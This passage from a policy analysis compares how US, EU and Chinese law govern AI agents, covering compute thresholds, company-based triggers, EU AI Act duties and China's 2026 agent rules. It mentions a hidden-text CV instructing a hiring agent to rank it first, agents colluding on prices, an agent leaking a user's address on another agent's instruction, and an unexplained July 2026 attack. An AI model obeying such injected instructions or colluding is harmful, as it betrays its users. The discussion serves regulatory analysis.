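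Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure the EU also uses. It would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. This is a practical fix because it covers more models while exempting small developers. The proposal still relies on the assumption that dangerous models take a lot of compute to train.

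Pretraining loss, another technical measure, would not necessarily work better. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested using it to pace development. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss would treat the three as nearly equal, and developers could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

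Governments can also act against a model by name. In June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and requested a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this a de facto licensing scheme in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*. This approach avoids the problem of thresholds, but developers can't know in advance which models will need approval. It also did not protect the public from a model in testing, since a version of GPT-5.6 was involved in the July attack.

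### The case for regulating the company

If no property of a model works well as a trigger, the law could base the trigger on the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a halfway design that is close to current American law, but they prefer a trigger that doesn't test the model at all. Their argument depends on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the weakness of compute as a proxy. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also getting harder to measure, because a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the production of artificial training data, and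 learning that continues after release. This was partly a forecast when they wrote it in 2025, and Anthropic's figures have since borne it out.

Their next premise is that nobody has a better trigger based on the model. A law could apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, and some appear only during training. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This premise is plausible, but it shows only that abilities shouldn't decide which companies the law covers. A covered company's duties can still depend on its models' abilities.

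The third premise is that risk comes from everything a company does, and from how its models combine. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the agent could consult the weaker model. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in one process can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

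Companies change more slowly than models do, and only a few firms are at the frontier. Legislators can follow annual spending more easily than training methods. A law that regulates companies rather than models also doesn't have to define a "new" model. It can require each developer to report at regular intervals on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and to report major decisions in between.

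The July incident supports the third premise particularly well. OpenAI owned the models, the test and the servers, and the danger came from how they were combined. A duty on the company would have applied whether or not the main model had passed 10^26 operations. But the premise is also a reason to regulate more than individual companies. If two models can be dangerous together inside one firm, they can also be when two firms own them, and neither firm's reports would describe the combination.

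Any spending test can miss new companies. A start-up with an efficient method might build a frontier model for well under $1 billion, and Anthropic's disclosure makes this more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold is meant to spare small firms and let scarce regulators focus on the largest risks. Their sample text also counts money that a firm plans to spend in the current year, so the law would cover a newly funded rival early. The FRONTIER Act is weaker here because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to count as "large". A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but had no revenue would not qualify.

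Existing firms might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to disregard such divisions, as they do in banking and bankruptcy law, especially because there are so few firms to watch. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' money together to prevent this kind of avoidance. Read literally, though, it treats companies as affiliates only when control runs through an intermediary. The definition should also cover direct control, because otherwise a parent and a subsidiary it owns outright might not be counted together.

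A more serious objection concerns models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report when a developer releases a frontier model's weights, but thousands of people can then build agents on the model, and the developer can't see or stop them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on companies would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They argue that rules on the leading firms would still be necessary because the newest systems would bring special risks, and they recommend spending heavily on defenses for critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

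A similar gap exists for firms that only assemble agents. A company might connect a million agents through its orchestration layer, using models it rents from others. Because it trains nothing, none of the four measures covers it. Neither does the sample text in the Carnegie proposal, which counts spending on developing or training models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the riskiest systems will mostly come from frontier developers or companies working for them. That was true in July, but it is less likely on an open agent platform, where the operator may have a small budget and strangers supply the agents. A trigger based on all computing costs could cover a large assembler, but it would still not cover a small platform with many connections.

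### State laws on use and the dispute over preemption

State laws that regulate uses of AI apply to these companies even if they train no models. The best-known example is Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024, which covered AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, on automated technology that materially influences such decisions. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices to the people affected and on human review after an unfavorable decision. A lighter rule in Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs relate to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

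These laws can cover harm from interactions between agents when it results from a decision about a person. If an applicant's agent and an employer's agent exchange messages and the employer's system wrongly rejects the applicant, Colorado's law gives the applicant someone to complain to. It does not help shoppers who overpay for a kettle because sellers' agents colluded, since it does not cover decisions about the price of such goods.

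Congress could override, or preempt, some of these laws. President Trump wants federal legislation to replace state AI rules. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is rigorous about catastrophic risk, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

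The June 2026 draft was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how companies distribute, offer or use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects such a clause to mainly affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public to be easier to preserve. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors describe their goal differently, as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. The three state laws mainly cover the same subjects.

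Development and use are hard to separate when a rule about use can affect training. Suppose a state requires every shopping agent sold there to ignore payment instructions from unknown agents. An app's maker might comply by changing the system prompt, so the requirement would appear to regulate use. But if the prompt proved unreliable, retraining the model might be the only effective method, and the developer could then argue that the state was regulating development. A limit on how many other agents each agent may contact would be less vulnerable to that challenge, because a platform's operator can impose it without changing any model.

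## Models, systems and intended purposes in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act covers both the development of AI models and their use, which American lawmakers are trying to separate. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere. The duties for a system depend mainly on its intended purpose, while those for a model depend on its capabilities.

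### Purposes and capabilities

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This definition covers many products, but the Act's most demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control.

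The intended purpose is "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", and regulators look for it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same program can therefore belong to different classes if one company sells it for planning holidays and another sells it for ranking job applicants. Purpose matters less for practices the Act bans outright. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) points out that a general-purpose agent can violate some bans, such as the one on subliminal manipulation, even if nobody intended it to.

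Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many systems. Such a model has no single purpose, so it did not fit a law that sorted systems by purpose. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models to the 2021 proposal.

Commission guidance treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has significant effects on the EU market or society, and can spread through the many systems that use the model.

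The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it could cover some of the powerful models that take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable way to respond to more efficient training.

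However, the Act's rules on models cover only models that a company places on the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind the July 2026 attack, so these rules may not have applied to it.

### Duties and dates

A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that puts a system into service under its own name is also a provider, even if it is the only user. A deployer uses a system professionally under its own authority. One company can be both provider and deployer, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

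| Duty-holder | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, respect copyright, inform companies that build on the model | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, and also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |
| Provider of a system that talks to people or generates content | Disclose that it is AI, mark its content as artificial | August 2026 |
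| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks and data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight, ensure accuracy and security, have the system assessed, monitor it after release | December 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system in use | The same dates |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

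If a company lawfully put a type of system on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk rules apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. An agent may lose this exemption quickly, because its maker may replace the model or add tools several times a year.

The duty to disclose AI covers only direct interaction with people, so on Hacker and Holweg's reading, an agent that uses an automated booking system does not have to identify itself. Neither agent in the kettle purchase would therefore have to disclose that it was AI while negotiating with the other.

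### A hiring agent and three companies

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations. A software firm adds an interface, memory, tools and an orchestration layer, and sells the result as an office assistant. A supermarket chain then gives the assistant its hiring criteria and access to job applications, and tells it to rank the candidates.

The developer is the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must assess and reduce that risk, and give the software firm the information about the model that the firm needs to comply. These duties apply whatever the firm's customers do with the assistant.

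The software firm is the provider of an AI system but not of a model, because prompts, tools and orchestration leave the model's weights unchanged. Under the Commission's one-third test, the firm would also become the provider of a modified model if it fine-tuned the model using more than about 2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning on office documents might take 10^22 operations, one two-thousandth of that amount.

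The firm could use 1.9 × 10^25 operations and still not count as a model provider, although that is nearly twice the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a new model. Because the test is a ratio, the largest models allow the largest modifications below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would also count a smaller modification if it significantly changed the model's risks.

It is harder to say when the assistant becomes high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies recruitment agents as high-risk because screening applicants is an Annex III use. The supermarket's version is therefore high-risk, but the assistant might already have been high-risk when the software firm first sold it.

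Hacker and Holweg think a general-purpose system is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends a high-risk use. They rely on Article 25(1)(c), which makes a company a provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule would be pointless if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published a month later, are stricter. If a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. On this reading, the software firm's sales materials would determine who has to comply. Article 25(1)(c) would still cover a customer who ignores a genuine exclusion. The guidelines are not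 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

| How the software firm presents the assistant | Provider of the hiring system | Must the firm help the supermarket under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, without excluding hiring | The software firm; the supermarket is only a deployer | Not applicable, since the firm owes the provider's duties itself |
| For office tasks, with high-risk uses clearly excluded | The supermarket | No |
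| Only for drafting letters, with no mention of high-risk uses | The supermarket | Yes |

In the first case, the software firm owes the high-risk duties if it sells the assistant after 2 December 2027. In the other two cases, the supermarket owes them if it puts the hiring agent into service after that date. The supermarket could also become the provider in the first case by putting its own name on the assistant or substantially modifying it.

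Once the supermarket is the provider, the software firm stops being the provider of that specific system. Article 25(2) requires the firm to cooperate with the supermarket, which under the Omnibus includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the firm clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. A firm that uses such wording to keep its assistant out of the high-risk class will therefore usually also be free of this duty when a customer ignores the wording. The supermarket would then have to show that the agent complies without being able to inspect much of it.

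Article 25(4) may help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including model suppliers, on the information and technical access the provider needs. Some open-source suppliers are exempt. But the supermarket would have little leverage over a software firm that had told it not to use the assistant for hiring.

The result could be different if a hospital used the assistant to diagnose patients. Under EU product law, software generally counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intended a medical use, so the hospital's decision might not make the assistant high-risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25 should override this rule, since otherwise a general-purpose agent could escape the high-risk duties in some of the most dangerous settings. The problem does not arise in hiring, because Annex III lists it directly.

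The three companies would also answer to different regulators. The EU's AI Office supervises the developer's model, while national authorities supervise the assistant and the supermarket's hiring system, and neither would automatically see the whole chain. If the developer and the software firm belonged to the same group, the AI Office would normally supervise the assistant too.

### The Code of Practice

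The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its safety chapter explains how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties, and it goes further on agents than the Act does. The Commission cites points in the Code on a model's "autonomous capabilities and its agentic use". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that providers must also test what a model can do when "integrated into broader systems with tools or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent. If the developer in the hiring example expected customers to build agents, it would have to test more than single questions and answers.

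The Code also covers interaction between agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find "coordination failures or collusion with other AI systems" among the possible sources of risk. But the only four risks that every provider has to assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An attack like the one in July would fall under at least one of these. For any other risk, the provider first decides whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

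Price collusion might fail the first of these tests. Much simpler software may have raised prices at German petrol stations, so a developer could argue that the risk does not depend on advanced capabilities. One could reply that language models can negotiate and conceal messages in ways that older pricing software cannot. The outcome would depend on how broadly the developer described the risk.

The Code is also vague about what a provider should do once it has found such a risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code gives no guidance on reducing risks that emerge only from interaction, and leaves unclear whether model providers are responsible for them. A developer can test copies of its model together, but not with every agent that its customers' agents will interact with.

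Following the Code is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but that codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, under which regulators would assume that providers complied. Gardhouse and colleagues incorrectly write that following the Code gives providers this presumption.

### Whether the Act is adequate for agents

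The European Commission says the Act's definitions of a system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Its critics mostly agree that the definitions cover agents. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system, and Hacker and Holweg reach the same conclusion. The disagreement is over whether rules written for other kinds of AI work well for agents.

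Gardhouse and colleagues use a vending machine to illustrate how the same agent can perform well in one setting and badly in another. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

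Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy assumes a correct answer, and many of an agent's tasks have none. However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level, and the provider must declare how it measured accuracy. The supermarket could compare the agent's shortlists with those of experienced recruiters, although the recruiters may share the agent's biases.

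The Act's security rules raise a similar problem. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the listed attacks include corrupted training data and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) but not hidden instructions. An applicant might use invisible text in a CV to instruct the agent to rank it first. A court could reasonably treat that CV as an adversarial example, and Article 15(4) already requires resilience to errors caused by "interaction with natural persons or other systems". A technical standard could resolve the doubt about hidden instructions without any change to the Act.

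Human oversight is harder. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but Gardhouse and Oueslati note that an agent may do something irreversible before anyone stops it. The supermarket can largely solve this by holding every rejection until a person approves it. This would not work for agents that trade with each other in fractions of a second.

Nannini and colleagues are more concerned about drift, the gradual change in an agent's behavior as it accumulates memories and adapts to feedback. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if nobody can trace this drift. Gardhouse and colleagues instead see the assumption of a stable product as a weakness in the law. The Act allows some change, because a change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment. The supermarket could therefore specify in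 advance what the agent may learn from past hires, but it would still need to detect when the agent exceeded those limits.

Hacker and Holweg are less worried about agents in general, whose risks they consider broadly similar to those of other AI systems. They identify two gaps in how the Act divides responsibility. The first is that a new provider like the supermarket cannot document how somebody else trained the model. Article 25(2) requires the system's initial provider to cooperate, but not the model's developer, which holds the training information. The Omnibus later made this duty more detailed without extending it to the developer. The written agreements under Article 25(4), which do cover model suppliers, partly fill this gap.

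The second gap concerns scaffolding. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world. Annex III does not list this use, and the company that assembled the agent has no duties as a model provider because it did no training. If the agent runs on a small model, the systemic-risk rules may not apply to the model's developer either. The Commission could designate the model or, under certain conditions, add a use to Annex III, but designation would put duties on the model's developer, not the company that assembled the agent. Hacker and Holweg therefore discuss whether such agents need their own legal category. The strongest argument they find against a new category is that most of the risk originates in the model, which the Act already regulates.

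The text is least clear about harm between agents that belong to different companies. Several agents within one product cause little difficulty, because the draft guidelines treat AI systems whose outputs feed into a shared decision as a single system, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026). If the supermarket uses one agent to read applications and another to score them, it has one high-risk system and cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work.

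Suppose an applicant's agent negotiates with the supermarket's. No company put the two agents on the market as a pair, so the pair has no provider. The supermarket has to make its agent robust, and the applicant's agent may have no high-risk duties at all. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that laws built around separate models and systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when agents operate in the real world. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and AI Office guidance to close the gaps. These could call for each provider to test its agent against others, but making anyone responsible for the pair would require new legislation.

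## Public services and agents as a class in Chinese law

In EU law, nobody is the provider of a pair of agents that belong to different companies. The Chinese government has published plans for connecting such agents, including a registry, digital identities and a common protocol. But China's existing binding AI rules mostly apply to services offered to the public.

### Services offered to the public

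China regulates AI through separate rules for different technologies, listed in the law firm Latham & Watkins's *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (artificial images, voices and other content) in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. The rules overlap, so the provider of one chatbot app may have to file its algorithm with the authorities, verify users' identities, label artificial content and check its training data.

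The generative AI rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, cover services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

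This trigger suits a government that wants to control what people read and see, but it leaves out agents that work inside an organization. If OpenAI had run its July 2026 test in China, the generative AI rules would not have applied, because the agents had no public users. If only the supermarket's recruiters used its hiring agent, the rules would probably not cover that agent either, although EU law treats it as high-risk. China's general laws on cybersecurity and personal data could still apply in both cases.

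Ethics rules that took effect in March 2026 partly fill this gap. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that they apply to companies, universities, research institutes and medical institutions that carry out AI research and development in China. An organization's own ethics committee reviews the work first. Outside experts must then review work in three high-risk categories, one of which is highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings. An internal experiment with agents could fall into that category. The rules regulate research activity, so the duty doesn't depend on a public launch.

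### Human-like AI services

The newest binding rules in this series cover AI companions. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins notes that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and education, among other services. An agent that only makes purchases is therefore not covered, though the measures may apply if it also provides companionship.

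A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch, however small the service. It must submit another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology significantly changes the service.

App stores also have a binding duty to verify, before listing a companion app, that the provider has completed the required assessment and filings. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health, so an order to stop the service would matter far more to a large company.

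The measures are less clear about who must comply when several companies contribute to a service. Dong and Wang (2026) criticize this in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese social science journal, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. This could help when one company designs a companion and another supplies its model.

The new rules may also have affected products sold as agents. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close their custom agent features on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) connected the closures to the measures. Doubao cited "product adjustment", according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). An industry observer whom Ma and Zhang interviewed thought that compliance and weak commercial prospects might both have contributed. Some users objected because the agents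 had been long-term companions.

### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, three of the five agencies behind the human-like AI measures issued a much broader document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The three were the national internet regulator, the state's main economic planning body and the industry ministry. Half of the document's 38 numbered items describe uses the government wants to encourage, from factory scheduling to court paperwork.

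Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the framework's definition of agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition treats agents as a class, whichever model they run on, because it has no threshold for computing power, users or revenue and doesn't depend on a purpose such as hiring. Read strictly, though, it requires all five abilities. The two Amazon bots behind the runaway textbook price only had to read a price, multiply it and post the result, so a lawyer could argue that they had no memory and were not agents.

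Item 6 divides decisions into three classes: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in which class. In the kettle purchase, the agent could reasonably compare shops alone but need authorization to pay. A decision to take out a loan might be reserved for the user.

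This scheme would help with some agent-to-agent harms. An agent that revealed its user's home address because another agent told it to would exceed its authorization. But the scheme protects only the agent's own user. If several shops' pricing agents learned to keep the kettle at €60, each could be doing what its owner had authorized.

Item 11 sorts agents into tiers by sector and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, cyberspace authorities and sector regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation. Item 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors, but they may include healthcare, transport, media and public security, where Item 3 supports mandatory standards.

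Sector is a reasonable guide to the harm one agent can do to the person it serves, but a weaker guide to how far harm can spread. An office assistant that exchanges messages with thousands of others could spread a malicious instruction widely and still be in the lighter tier. Recall is also difficult, because withdrawing one version of an agent would not undo instructions it had already passed to other companies' agents.

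The lighter tier depends heavily on platforms, but items 13 and 14 require little of them. Authorities are to "guide" development platforms, where people build agents, and distribution platforms, where people get them, to adopt fair rules, user agreements and privacy policies. Authorities are also to encourage platforms to join voluntary credit evaluations, which would penalize false advertising, hidden defects and similar conduct. Neither item requires a platform to monitor messages between agents or limit how many others an agent may contact. The human-like AI measures place a narrower but binding duty on app stores.

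### Registry, identities and protocol

Item 4 sets out a plan to connect agents through an "intelligent internet". It would include registration platforms where agents have digital identities, declare their abilities and can find one another. Users of the registry could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, protocols and compliance certificates. This could help investigators find whoever is behind an agent, at least if the agent used its registered identity. Item 3 promotes a common standard called the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP).

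On 26 June 2026, China's market regulator made part of this plan more concrete by releasing a seven-part national standard on connecting agents. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes it as a guideline that covers the overall architecture, identity codes and the use of tools. State television presented it as a unified identity system for all AI agents. But a technical standard for identity codes doesn't by itself oblige every operator to register, and connecting agents is not among the fields for which item 3 supports mandatory standards.

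The Opinions leave much undecided. Item 4 tells officials to "study" the architecture, "explore" registration platforms and "research" identity systems, payments and conflict resolution. Items 6 and 11 use firmer verbs, but they mainly instruct agencies to develop rules. A company could not tell from item 11 whether it must file a particular agent, or with whom.

The text of the Opinions contains no effective date and no penalties, and the official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), gives no enforcement date either. Some summaries nevertheless say that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. That is when the human-like AI measures took effect, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. The two documents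 are easy to confuse because some of the same agencies published them four weeks apart, and two well-known apps closed their "agents" on 15 July.

The Opinions can still influence companies. In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes them as a supporting document for the government's "AI+" program, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. Wang thinks the Opinions give public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms rules for pilots and deployment, and expects legislation to follow. A state-owned bank might therefore require its suppliers to comply with the Opinions, even though no court could fine the suppliers for refusing.

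### Security guidance for OpenClaw-type agents

While the agencies were preparing the Opinions, OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an agent on their own computer, was spreading quickly in China. In March 2026 the country's computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw combined weak default settings with extensive system permissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). An attacker who manipulated such an agent could reach passwords and confidential business data.

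On 22 March, the team and an industry association published advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. According to *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, they recommended that ordinary users install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the rest of the system). The team issued a further advisory on 17 April.

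The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafted a guide for organizations whose staff might install OpenClaw themselves, a danger that Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) calls the "shadow agent". The committee published the draft on 31 March, took comments until 15 April and issued the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The final title refers to "intelligent agents" instead of OpenClaw.

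The guide is not binding. In the preface to another guide in the series, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), TC260 describes these documents as technical publications that offer practical guidance on standards. A regulator deciding whether a company had met its duties under cybersecurity law might still consider whether it followed the guide.

*TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, by the trade association USITO, explains that TC260's guide covers an agent's assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning. A separate guide from an industry alliance, AIIA (2026), covers installation, use and removal. It calls for trustworthy operation, controlled permissions and traceable risks, and reports that Chinese pilots in finance, manufacturing and government keep OpenClaw on internal networks with minimal permissions. Removal deserves as much care as installation because an agent can leave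 behind material that gives others access, as happened inside OpenAI in July.

All this advice is about making one organization's agents safer, but a draft that TC260 published on 29 July deals directly with how agents interact. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists the draft's safeguards for identity, access, communication, registration and the use of tools. The draft also covers "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent's false statement misleads a second agent, which then misleads others. Comments closed on 12 August. A final version would still be guidance, but the draft addresses agent-to-agent harm more directly than any binding Chinese rule does.

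### Binding rules since May

The closest thing to a binding rule on agents since May is a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published on 6 November 2026. According to Zhou (2026), in the Xinhua report *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, the notice adds risk assessment and more detailed requirements to the testing of devices for access to telecom networks. It covers data security, an agent's permissions and how the agent carries out tasks. A maker needs an upgrade plan, an expert evaluation and a consultation before it sends an online update to devices already in use.

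The rule on updates is useful because an agent can change a great deal after its first test. The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, so a shop could refuse the agent on a customer's phone. However, an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers is not preinstalled, and testing phones one by one would not show how millions of them behave together.

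A draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures would be binding if the government adopted it. The cyberspace administration published it on 3 July and took comments until 2 August. CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) explains that providers would need approval from the telecom authority, and that the draft has provisions on AI. A law professor quoted in the article counts agents among today's information services. But the draft would again regulate services, so it would do little about agents used inside a company.

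Twenty organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, also launched a voluntary convention on agents at a conference in November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists commitments on trust, shared infrastructure and compatibility between different developers' systems. The lead organization is a research institute under the industry ministry, so the convention isn't purely private, but its members supervise themselves with help from industry associations and the public.

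| Document | What it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules | Mainly services offered to the public | Binding |
| AI ethics rules | AI research and development | In force on a trial basis since March |
| Human-like AI measures | Companion services offered to the public | Binding since 15 July |
| Notice on devices | Devices with preinstalled agents | Issued in November, enforced through network access testing |
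| Implementation Opinions | Agents as a class | Government policy, with no penalties |
| Agent connection standard | Identities and links between agents | Published in June as a guideline |
| TC260 guide | Deployment and use of agents | Guidance since 1 July |
| TC260 interaction draft | Links between agents, and between agents and tools | Draft guidance |
| Revised internet information rules | Internet information services | Draft regulation |

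### Whether China was first

Geopolitechs writes that the Opinions are the first sign of China treating agents as infrastructure and as something to govern in their own right. The claim is about Chinese policy and does not mean that China was the first country to do this.

Singapore published a policy on agents before China did, releasing its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, as HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) points out. Cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance, NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), a week before the Opinions. The EU also recognized harm between agents as a regulatory problem before China did. Its Code of Practice listed collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk ten months before the Opinions.

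China has a stronger claim to be the first to plan how agents connect. The joint guidance helps organizations secure the agents they build or use, and under the EU's Code, each provider examines its own model. The Opinions instead propose shared infrastructure for agents with different owners, and the market regulator published a national standard for part of it within two months. For now this is mainly a plan to build an agent ecosystem rather than regulate one, because the Opinions make nobody responsible for harm that its agents cause together.

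## Firms, devices, agreements and trading venues in sectoral law

Stock exchanges have dealt with harm between automated traders for more than a decade under laws that rarely mention AI, while China is still working out how to govern interactions between AI agents. Legislators usually choose what a sectoral law regulates based on an activity, such as trading shares, diagnosing patients or fixing prices. The law applies whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent carries out the activity, so legislators don't have to define AI or choose a compute threshold.

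### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

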